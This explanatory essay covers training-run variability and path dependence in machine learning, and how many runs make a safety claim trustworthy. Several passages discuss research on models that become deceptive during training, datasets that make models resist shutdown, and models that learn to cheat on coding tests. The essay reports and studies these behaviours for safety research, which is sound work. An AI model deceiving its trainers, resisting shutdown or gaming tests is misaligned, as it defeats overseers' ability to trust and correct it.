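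evhub cites evidence for both extremes. The 100 BERT models point to high path dependence, as does reinforcement learning, where one setup may succeed on some attempts and learn nothing on others. Grokking points the other way: a model trained on arithmetic makes little sense of the task for a long time, then settles on an exact algorithm. Mingard and colleagues also found that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as one would by drawing weights at random and keeping those that fit the data. In 2022 evhub leaned slightly toward low path dependence but thought both possible. He also allowed for cases in between, where early checkpoints and other runs are both good guides.

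The two extremes call for different arguments about deception. If the path matters, evhub looks at how many changes lead to each kind of model and how much each change improves performance. Timing matters in this case because if a model already has the intended goal when it learns how its training works, becoming deceptive would not improve its score, and gradient descent would not push it that way. A developer would want to examine checkpoints from before the model learns how its training works. If the path doesn't matter, the argument depends on which kind of model is simplest. Robert Kirk objected in a comment that a deceptive model also has to represent the training objective to perform well. An honest model could use the same representation as its goal, so it need not be more complex.

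In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Carlsmith points out that the path may not matter. (SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, trains a model on one small batch of data at a time.) If training strongly favors one kind of model and can always find a way to it, then enough training will produce that kind, whatever came first. Training could favor either deceptive or non-deceptive models, since a deceptive model can have a simpler goal but needs extra computation to work out when to deceive.

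If the path training takes does matter, developers could try to train out bad goals before the model understands its situation. Carlsmith cautions that developers may not think of every bad goal or know when the model gains that understanding. He adds that a model pretrained on a vast amount of text may be close to it from the start.

Carlsmith also doubts that training can make a model deceptive in a single step. Gradient descent works in small steps, and each has to raise the reward. Suppose a model's goal is to collect gold coins in the current round of a game. If the goal changed to collecting them for all time, the model would have a reason to behave well in training so that it could get more coins later. But gradient descent will make this change only if partial versions of it also raise the reward. Very many long-term goals would motivate deception, though, so one of them may be close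 to the model's current goal. The intended goal may be just as close, because training has been pushing the model toward it.

None of these arguments is based on a count of runs that became deceptive. They are most useful for identifying what to measure, such as whether a model's goals at an early checkpoint persist.

### When every run agrees

If runs of the same recipe differ by more than the noise in the test, some detail of training must have changed the result, so variation across seeds is direct evidence of path dependence. Agreement between runs shows that the seed matters little for the behavior tested, but the runs may all have learned the same wrong thing.

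evhub describes an agent that learned to play a video game in which the gold coin was always at the right-hand edge. It learned to go right instead of going to the coin. A new seed would not have corrected this, because both rules earned the same reward in every round. Moving the coin would. In another of his examples, an image classifier learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. When the colors are swapped, it always goes by color, although shape fits the training data equally well. All 100 BERT models failed on passive sentences in the same way.

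Low path dependence therefore has a drawback for safety. A hidden fault would appear in almost every run of a recipe or in almost none, so a developer whose model had the fault could not get rid of it by rerunning the same recipe. With high path dependence, some runs might be free of the fault, but the developer would need a test to identify them.

Agreement between runs on the tested inputs also doesn't establish that they agree on others. To show that training always leads to equivalent models, researchers would have to show that the runs agree on practically every input, including rare ones. The BERT models agreed closely on MNLI, so a developer who tested them only on MNLI would have concluded that path dependence was low.

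### Does more pretraining make fine-tuning more predictable?

According to an argument from another alignment forum, fine-tuning the largest language models is probably path dependent, and more pretraining would make it less so. Fine-tuning runs that start from BERT often differ, and BERT's pretraining stopped far short of convergence, the point at which further training brings almost no improvement. Models that were pretrained for longer, such as RoBERTa, gain more when researchers average the weights of several fine-tuned copies. Averaging works only when there is no large loss barrier between the copies, so these copies probably lie in one region of low loss and rely on similar internal mechanisms. The largest language models also stop well before convergence, because they see most of their data only once.

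The proposed explanation is that a base model has many features that could solve the new task. After short pretraining, several combinations of features look about equally useful, and which one a run adopts depends on chance. After longer pretraining, one combination stands out and every run uses it. The author wrote the argument in about two hours and presented it as speculation that experiments could test.

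Experiments give this argument mixed support. RoBERTa models did not divide into clear groups as BERT models did, but Juneja and colleagues found that the barriers between RoBERTa models were about as high as those between BERT models. In the language models that Kwok and colleagues tested, more pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable. Low barriers don't guarantee similar behavior, and a high learning rate could undo the effect of longer pretraining by carrying a run out of the region where it started.

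Another objection is that all this concerns models that learn from fixed data. In reinforcement learning, a model's own behavior determines what it trains on next. One contributor to these discussions expects this to be the main source of path dependence that matters for safety. Two supervised runs still see the same examples after their models become slightly different. In reinforcement learning, a model that happens to try a strategy and earns a reward will use it more often, while another model may never try it.

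When two strategies earn the same reward and training strengthens whichever one the model happens to sample, reinforcement learning can behave somewhat like a game with an urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. A player repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color, which makes that color more likely to be drawn again. The share of red balls eventually settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

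There is little direct evidence from language models, although reinforcement learning increased the spread between seeds in two of the three models that Liu and colleagues trained on political opinions. People have raised the same concern about reasoning models, because training a model on its own written reasoning creates a similar loop.

### Clues in the base model and early checkpoints

In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park checked which early measurements would have predicted how each of their 278 small models eventually generalized. Pretraining loss and all but one of the other summary measures they tried were of little use.

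The exception was a linear probe, a simple formula used to predict the correct answer from a model's internal activity. Yang and Park gave each pretrained model 2,500 questions from the fine-tuning task and recorded its activity at the point where it would answer. They fitted the probe to some of these recordings and tested it on the rest, without changing the model. The 10% of models with the best probe scores included 7 of the 15 that generalized best, while the 10% with the lowest pretraining loss included 2. A developer who fine-tuned models in random order would need about 17 attempts on average to find one of the 15, compared with 3 or 4 when choosing only from the 10% with the best probe scores.

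The probe still missed 8 of the 15, and it may not be better than pretraining loss. The 95% interval for the difference in the share of good models between the probe's top tenth and pretraining loss's top tenth runs from −4 to 41 percentage points, which includes zero.

Measurements during training were more informative. When Yang and Park fine-tuned from checkpoints with the same pretraining loss, the results had a correlation of 0.84 with those from the finished models. Much of the outcome was therefore settled by those checkpoints, although some models reached that loss only near the end of pretraining, which raises the correlation. Accuracy on familiar questions after the first 4% of fine-tuning also roughly predicted how the models would rank on generalization.

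They also tried slowing changes to the model's internal representation during fine-tuning. Models with a poor representation could then no longer fit even the familiar questions, so the familiar test better predicted which models would generalize, with an AUROC of 0.95. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen model that generalizes scores higher than a randomly chosen one that does not, so guessing gives 0.5. But this method requires a complete fine-tuning run.

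All these measurements compare base models with different pretraining seeds. They can't explain why fine-tuning runs from one borderline base model varied so much, because a measurement of the base model is the same for all of those runs.

Early checkpoints predict some behaviors better than others. BERT runs that would fail to learn a task usually performed poorly early on, but misalignment in some of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became detectable only near the end of training.

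Misaligned models answer some questions much worse than others, and Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which ones from the base model. They recorded the model's internal activity on each question before fine-tuning and measured how strongly it pointed in each of 150 random directions. They then fitted a formula that used these measurements to predict the alignment scores after fine-tuning. On questions left out of the fitting, the formula explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores.

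This could help an auditor choose questions. It doesn't predict how seeds will differ, because every seed starts with the same activity on the same questions. A developer also couldn't use the formula before any training, because fitting it requires scores from an already fine-tuned model.

### Forecasts from the training data

A forecaster could also look at the dataset itself. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark of more than 5,000 such predictions. For each one, the forecaster is given a model, a dataset and one of 16 kinds of bad behavior, such as flattery or deception, and estimates the probability that fine-tuning will increase that behavior. An increase counts only if it is statistically significant and larger than the model's usual drift after training on harmless data. The team measured each behavior with 200 multiple-choice questions.

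Chen and colleagues tested forecasters on the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which had appeared in the forecasters' training examples. The behavior increased in 95 of the 426 test cases. Leading language models did badly when asked directly for a probability, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. Models that forecast their own changes did slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.45.

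The best forecaster reached 0.80. It combines four numbers:

- how often the behavior increased in earlier fine-tuning runs;
- how consistently the dataset pushes toward that behavior, as judged by language models that read it;
- the highest such rating that the dataset gets for any of the 16 behaviors;
- how often the model already shows the behavior before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression turns these four predictors into a probability. When all four are average, the forecast is about 12%. When both ratings of the dataset are one standard deviation above average, it rises to about 48%. Leaving out the ratings lowered AUROC to 0.74, so rating the dataset helps, but much of the forecaster's performance comes from information about which behaviors commonly increase.

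Chen and colleagues also report the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the probabilities. The best forecaster scored 0.134. A constant forecast of 25%, the rate in the training examples, would have scored 0.17, so the improvement is moderate. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ranked the cases nearly as well when given the same four numbers, but its probabilities were less accurate than the constant forecast, with a Brier score of 0.206.

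When the leading language models were shown how weaker models had changed after training on the same dataset, their AUROCs also rose, to between 0.72 and 0.76. This suggests that a dataset often has similar effects on different models.

In a second project, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) looked for datasets whose effects are hard to predict. They used automated search to create 6,575 small datasets, most with about 150 examples. Training Qwen3-1.7B on each dataset increased one of eight target behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if in the 19th century. Many of the datasets look like ordinary training data. One contains everyday questions with unremarkable answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism by apologizing repeatedly.

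The team asked machine learning researchers to read some of these datasets and pick which of eight behaviors each would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right in 63% of 168 attempts. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most datasets increase several of the behaviors and any of them counted as correct. A version of GPT-5.6 was right 86% of the time.

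About 67% of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 also gave that answer often. On a stricter measure that counted only the target behavior, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 scored 57%, while guessing would have scored 12.5%.

This is consistent with the poor results that Chen and colleagues found for leading language models, because the tasks differed. In the study with the researchers, every dataset was known to have an effect, and the task was to identify it. The task in the forecasting benchmark was to predict whether there would be an effect at all, and most cases had none.

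Ye and colleagues also trained five other models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on every dataset. The target behavior increased in all five models for 72% of the datasets. Switching models is a bigger change than switching seeds, so these side effects probably come mainly from the data. But the effects that were harder to predict were less consistent across the models. The share was 84% for datasets whose effect every automated auditor had predicted and 53% for those whose effect none had predicted.

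Some datasets did not produce their effect again when the team retrained on them, probably partly because of how the team selected them. The search kept datasets that had raised the target behavior in a single run, and the stricter check afterwards rescored the stored answers from that run. So a dataset that owed its effect to a lucky seed could pass both stages.

### An average, a probability or a single run

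Only one of the predictors can give different forecasts for two runs that are identical except for their fine-tuning seed.

| Predictor | What it tells apart | Result | Can differ between fine-tuning seeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | Base models | 2 of the 15 best in the top tenth | No |
| Linear probe | Base models | 7 of the 15 best in the top tenth | No |
| Activity before fine-tuning | Test questions | 20–50% of the variation explained | No |
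| Best forecaster of Chen and colleagues | Mainly datasets and behaviors | AUROC of 0.80 | No |
| GPT-5.6 reading a dataset | Behaviors that a dataset causes | 86%, with guessing at 50% | No |
| Sweeney's formula for data order | Two orders of the same data | 57% after 20 AdamW steps per source, with guessing at 50% | Yes |

The evidence is strongest for predicting average effects. Forecasters can tell, better than chance, which datasets tend to increase a bad behavior, and many of these effects carry over to other models. Such forecasts are useful for deciding which data to examine or remove. However, all of this evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning on small datasets, and the benchmark's multiple-choice questions are only a proxy for how a model behaves in conversation.

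Forecasting the probability that a given recipe will go wrong is harder to test. The best forecaster is well calibrated, so the behavior increases in about 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% probability. But these are different cases, and the labels recording whether the behavior increased do not come from repeated training. Chen and colleagues checked the labels by simulating new answers from the same fine-tuned models, and about 2% of the labels changed. Retraining with new seeds might change more.

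Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 training recipes a 30% chance of producing a misaligned model, a developer runs each recipe once, and 30 of the models are misaligned. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but the developer can't tell from one run per recipe whether a new seed would fix a bad run. If every recipe has a 30% chance of going wrong, a new seed would usually fix it. If 30 of the recipes always go wrong and the other 70 never do, a new seed would never help. If the developer ran every recipe again with a new seed, about 9 would go wrong both times in the first case and 30 in the second.

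No predictor in the table usefully forecasts an individual run before it starts. Sweeney's formula uses the actual order of the data, but under ordinary training conditions it soon does little better than guessing. Although the seed fixes all the random choices in advance, the only known way to learn their effect is to train the model and test it, perhaps starting with an early checkpoint.

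## How many runs does a trustworthy claim need?

A training script with a fixed seed may give the same score every time somebody runs it. This exact repetition shows that the reported number came from the reported procedure. Replication means getting the same finding when the random choices change. Fixing the seed helps with exact repetition but can hide a failure to replicate. For example, the Greek reasoning recipe could score 76% every time with seed 42 but 69% with seed 43, and running only seed 42 would not reveal the difference.

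The number of runs needed, and what has to change between them, depends on the claim.

| Claim | What has to vary |
|---|---|
| This script produces this score | Nothing |
| This model answers 76% of such questions correctly | The questions and, if the model samples, its answers |
| This recipe produces models that score about 76% | The fine-tuning seed |
| This dataset makes models safer | The fine-tuning seed, the base model and the settings |

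Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, examined how researchers used seeds in 85 language-processing papers from 2015 to 2021 that mentioned both random seeds and neural networks. In 24 of the papers, the researchers used a single fixed seed, and some said they did so for reproducibility. In another 24, they compared methods by their scores over several seeds, with all other settings fixed. Bethard calls both practices risky. In the other 37, they used seeds to choose the best model, combine the votes of several models or measure sensitivity to the seed, which Bethard considers safe. Risky uses did not become rarer over the years. The search missed papers that never mention a seed, and many of those probably used only one.

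Bethard's objection to the second group applies only to some claims. Varying just the seed is the right way to compare two fixed recipes. But a claim that one method is better in general needs more evidence, because the chosen learning rate, for example, may happen to suit only one of the methods.

### When the same seed gives a different result

A fixed seed doesn't guarantee exact repetition either, because of the rounding differences described at the start. These differences are larger in BF16, the 16-bit format in which most language models run, where the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 gives 1.0078 if the program adds the two small numbers first, but 1 if it starts from 1 and adds them one at a time.

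Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured what this does to a finished model's answers. They ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes (the number of questions processed together). For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, the standard deviation of accuracy across configurations was 9.2 points on the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics contest and 1.0 point on the 500 problems of MATH500. In FP32, a 32-bit format, the standard deviations were 0 and 0.1 points.

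The differences arise where two words are almost equally likely. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one configuration, but on another it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. After one word changes, the rest of the answer can change too. In BF16, over 90% of the MATH500 answers differed somewhere between configurations, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

Someone who uses a model over the internet can't control the batch size. Online models give varying answers mainly because the batch size changes with the number of other users, according to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (quoted in Willison, 2025). Thinking Machines released code that avoids the problem for Qwen3-8B.

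FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and computing in 32, which used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing answers below 3.4%. They recommend using FP32 when reporting a single greedy run, and averaging over many sampled answers otherwise.

Rounding during testing changes only a model's answers, but rounding during training also changes its weights. Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, fine-tuned a tiny language model of about 12,000 weights to give the last digit of the sum of two digits. A run succeeded if the model got at least 70% of the sums it had not seen in training right. Ootani then repeated each run with the same seed, data order and starting weights, but on a different number of processor threads or a different kind of chip. Both changes affect only the rounding.

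| Change | Seeds | Successes before | Successes after | Seeds with a different outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 processor thread to 4 | 300 | 74 | 81 | 49 |
| From an ordinary processor to a GPU | 100 | 86 | 85 | 19 |

Results did not repeat exactly for about one seed in six, and one model's best accuracy fell from 80% to 0%. But the success rate barely changed, so a claim about the rate would replicate on either machine. Ootani had suspected from earlier results that changing the thread count cut the success rate from 95% to 55% and that using a GPU cut it from 95% to 45%. Neither effect appeared in a comparison over many paired seeds.

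Ootani doesn't claim that large models are equally sensitive, but rounding can matter at a larger scale too. It apparently did when Chang and colleagues pretrained a billion-parameter model twice with the same seed.

### New answers from the same model

In many papers that report results "over ten seeds", the seeds are evaluation seeds, each of which produces a new set of answers from the same trained model. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine reasoning models with 20 evaluation seeds each. Scores varied by up to 15 points across seeds on AIME 2024, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. Running the same model on five computing clusters changed its score by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds.

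They then retested models that other teams had improved with reinforcement learning. All the models in this table started from the same small DeepSeek model. The scores are averages over ten evaluation seeds, with the standard deviation across seeds after the ± sign.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
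| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several tests, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant gain. DeepScaleR did improve. Its lead of 8.3 points on AIME 2024 is 3.2 times the standard error of the difference, which is √((4.8² + 6.6²)/10), or 2.6 points.

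Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation seeds on tests this small. That is enough to expose many false gains. But the released DeepScaleR model came from one training run, so its score is weak evidence of how reliably the training recipe works.

### How many runs does it take to detect a difference?

Suppose a researcher compares two recipes whose scores have the same standard deviation σ between training runs, and the true difference between their averages is Δ. The number of runs needed for each recipe is approximately

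n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/Δ)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the recipes are equally good, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference when it is real. Kirouane and Petrocheilos applied this formula to their Greek models, with σ = 4.4 points. Their largest effect was 6.3 points, which gives

n = 2 × (3.24 × 4.4/6.3)² = 10.2

or 11 runs per recipe after rounding up. A 3.2-point effect needs 40. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of runs, because Δ is squared. They could not afford either experiment.

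*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, does the same calculation with a standard deviation of about 5 points and an 80% chance of detection. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, and detecting a 2-point gain, which is typical of published results, takes about 100.

Fixed rules are simpler but may not suit the effect being studied. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends at least 10 seeds and calls 30 comfortable. With σ = 4.4, 10 runs per recipe would be enough to reliably detect a difference of 6.4 points, and 30 would be enough for a difference of 3.7 points.

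The formula also needs a value for σ, which a few runs estimate poorly. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for σ after n runs is s√((n − 1)/b) to s√((n − 1)/a), where s is the observed standard deviation and a and b are the 2.5% and 97.5% points of a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For three runs, a is 0.051 and b is 7.38, which gives the range of 2.3 to about 28 points mentioned earlier for the Greek models. To detect the 6.3-point effect, the sample-size formula gives 3 runs per recipe at the low end of that range and about 400 at the high end. Ten runs with the same observed spread would narrow the interval to 3.0–8.0 points.

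Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, suggest planning with a cautious upper estimate of the variance from the pilot runs. In their experiments, this made the main study much less likely to be too small. The formula is also a poor guide when scores form two clusters, in which case it is better to compare the share of successful runs.

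Showing that two recipes are equally good takes just as much work. Researchers often conclude that they are because the difference between them isn't statistically significant, but almost no difference is significant with only two or three runs. Knopov and Shvai choose a margin in advance and test whether the data rule out any larger difference. In one of their cases, two ways of training an image model scored within 0.006 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1, with two runs each and a margin of 0.01. Even if the methods were identical, two runs each would have shown that the difference was within the margin only about 3% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would require 12 runs each. The claim that fine-tuning did not make a model less safe is of the same kind, so two harmless-looking runs support it only weakly.

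### How many clean runs rule out a bad disposition?

Sometimes the outcome of a run is a yes or a no, such as whether the model becomes misaligned. Let p be the probability that a run of the recipe produces a misaligned model. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

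| Clean runs, with no bad ones | Upper bound on the probability of a bad run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Three runs without a failure are therefore compatible with a recipe that fails more than half the time. For more than about ten runs, the bound is approximately 3/n.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, reports a case with no successes in eight runs. It puts the upper bound on the success rate at 37%, slightly higher than this formula gives, because it uses a two-sided interval. The paper adds that the sample size is still eight runs even if each model is tested on 200 questions.

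The bounds in the table hold only if the test detects every bad model. If it detects only half of them, the upper bound on the rate of bad models doubles, reaching 52% for ten clean results.

When all n runs are bad, the same arithmetic gives a lower bound on p of 0.05^(1/n). DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned in both of its runs on insecure code, so the probability of misalignment for that recipe is at least 22%, with 95% confidence. A single bad run proves that the recipe can go wrong but gives little information about how often.

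### The best of several seeds

Reporting only the best run makes a recipe look better than it is. If scores are normally distributed, the best run's expected lead over the average depends only on the standard deviation and the number of seeds.

| Seeds tried | Expected lead of the best run, in standard deviations | In points, if the SD is 4.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6.8 |
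| 25 | 1.97 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.0 |

A researcher who compares the best of five seeds of a new method with one run of the old method should expect a 5-point gain even if the new method changes nothing.

Choosing the best run is still reasonable for someone who wants one good model rather than a comparison of methods. The benefit depends on how much of the spread between runs is real. If σ_total is the observed standard deviation and σ_real is the standard deviation with luck on the test removed, the chosen model's true lead over the average run is on average σ_real²/σ_total times the number in the middle column. With Jordan's raw and corrected standard deviations for the paraphrase task, the best of five BERT-base runs would appear to be 0.9 points better than average but would really be only 0.06 points better. For BERT-large, the apparent lead would be 2.6 points and the real lead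 2.2. Testing the chosen model on fresh items removes the exaggeration.

Researchers can select a favorable seed without intending to. In *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) tried 10,000 seeds for an image classifier and found a gap of almost 2 points between the best and the worst, which is larger than the difference that field usually counts as an improvement. Picard also warns that when many teams try similar methods and the highest score gets attention, the field as a whole is searching for lucky seeds.

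Selecting among runs is more dangerous with a safety test. Suppose a training recipe always produces a harmful model and the test misses 10% of harmful models. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes has an 88% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts, and the model that passes will still be harmful.

### Why the run is the unit of analysis

Counting answers instead of training runs can make an estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose a recipe's models give harmful answers to 40% of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points between runs. A researcher trains four models and collects 1,000 answers from each. Treating the 4,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 0.8 points. But answers from the same model share the effects of its training run, and the variation between models alone gives a standard error of 8/√4, or 4 points. Collecting ten times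 as many answers from these four models would reduce the first figure to 0.2 points but leave the second at 4.

Knopov and Shvai simulated this mistake. When results varied widely between runs, 95% intervals that accounted only for the choice of test items contained the true difference about 53% of the time. Adding runs did not help if the calculation still ignored the variation between them.

Jose and Stastny (2026) show how to handle the problem in *Shallow Beliefs*, a study of misalignment. Models that learn to cheat on programming tests by exploiting faults in them can become misaligned more broadly. They asked whether a model would avoid this if it was first trained on documents that describe such cheating as acceptable. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 of these documents and then used reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems that reward cheating. They did four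 reinforcement learning runs after training on the documents and five without that training.

The documents increased misalignment. The four models trained on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the other five scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The error bars in the paper's main chart are based on evaluation samples pooled from all the runs in a group. Jose and Stastny point out that this can understate the variation between runs, so they reduced each run to one score and did a permutation test on the nine scores.

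There are 126 ways to choose which four of nine scores belong to the first group. If the documents had no effect, every choice would be equally likely. The four highest scores all came from models trained on the documents, and no other choice gives as large a difference in either direction. The p-value is therefore 1/126, or 0.008. Larger gaps between the scores or more questions per model could not have made it lower. Two groups of five have the same minimum, 2/252, because there are 252 choices and swapping the two groups gives an equally large difference in the opposite direction. With three runs in each group the minimum is 2/20, or 0.10, so this test can never reach the usual 5% threshold.

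Other tests can give smaller p-values with so few runs, but only by assuming that the distribution of scores has a particular shape, and three runs are too few to check that assumption.

The four runs with documents also appear to start from a single document-trained model. If so, they repeat the reinforcement learning but not the document training. Repeating the document training might produce a model that reacts differently, and these nine runs can't show how differently.

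### Pairing seeds and saving compute

Researchers can sometimes make do with fewer runs by using the same seeds for both methods and comparing the scores seed by seed. Luck that affects both runs in a pair then cancels out. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in small grid worlds, compares its designs this way on 30 shared seeds. The number of pairs needed is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × V/Δ²

where V is the variance of the difference within a pair and z₁ and z₂ are the two constants from the earlier formula. If ρ is the correlation between paired scores, V equals 2σ²(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.5, the 3.2-point effect in the Greek study would need 20 pairs instead of 40 runs per recipe. With no correlation, pairing saves nothing.

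Seeds probably don't correlate so strongly in fine-tuning. In the BERT experiments of Dodge and colleagues, most of the variance on RTE came from particular combinations of initialization and data order, and changing the recipe could easily change how those combinations perform. Two recipes with different datasets don't share a data order. Pairing runs by seed also restricts the permutation test to swapping the two scores within each pair. Five pairs allow 32 arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

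Repeating a training run takes more compute for larger models, so researchers usually do fewer repeats. In one set of experiments, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) uses three to five seeds for models of up to 64 million weights, but only one to three for models of 163 and 431 million. Some of its other results, including one at 7 billion weights, come from single runs. The paper reports these run counts and treats checkpoints from one run as repeated measurements of that run, not as extra runs.

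A researcher with a limited budget gains the most precision from the first few seeds. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the 95% interval was about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. Stopping bad runs early also saves compute, but a researcher who leaves them out of the results will underestimate how often the recipe fails.

Repeating only the standard recipe is another compromise. Suppose ten runs of it have a standard deviation of 4.4 points, and a new recipe is run only once. If the new recipe has the same spread, its score must differ from the average of the ten by more than 2.26 × 4.4 × √(1 + 1/10), or about 10 points, to be significant at the 5% level. This comparison can't support claims about small improvements, but it can still detect a large effect such as a collapse in refusals.

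### What to report

A paper that makes a claim about a recipe should give:

- the score of every training run, including failed ones, since an average and a standard deviation hide clusters;
- the number of training seeds and the number of evaluation seeds, as separate figures;
- what each seed controlled, after checking that changing it really changes the data order;
- how many runs the researchers tried before choosing the ones they report, and how they chose;
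- the hardware, software versions, number format and batch size.

The last item matters mainly for exact repetition. The others tell readers whether the finding is likely to hold with another seed.

### When there is only one large run

A developer who can do only one training run can't estimate how often the recipe fails. By the formula above, one run without a failure still leaves an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. But users will interact only with the model from that run, and the developer can test it as thoroughly as the testing budget allows.

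For a claim about a single model, the sample size is the number of answers. If the model gives no harmful answers to 3,000 prompts drawn independently from the kind it will receive in use, the 95% upper bound on its rate of harmful answers to such prompts is 0.1%. This bound assumes that the grader recognizes harmful answers and that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. It doesn't cover other kinds of prompts, so the developer also needs tests that target particular failures, including tests on unfamiliar inputs for which competing rules give different answers.

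The developer should run these tests on the final weights, with the number format and serving software that users will get. The results apply only to those weights, so a retrained model needs testing again, even if the data and seed are the same.
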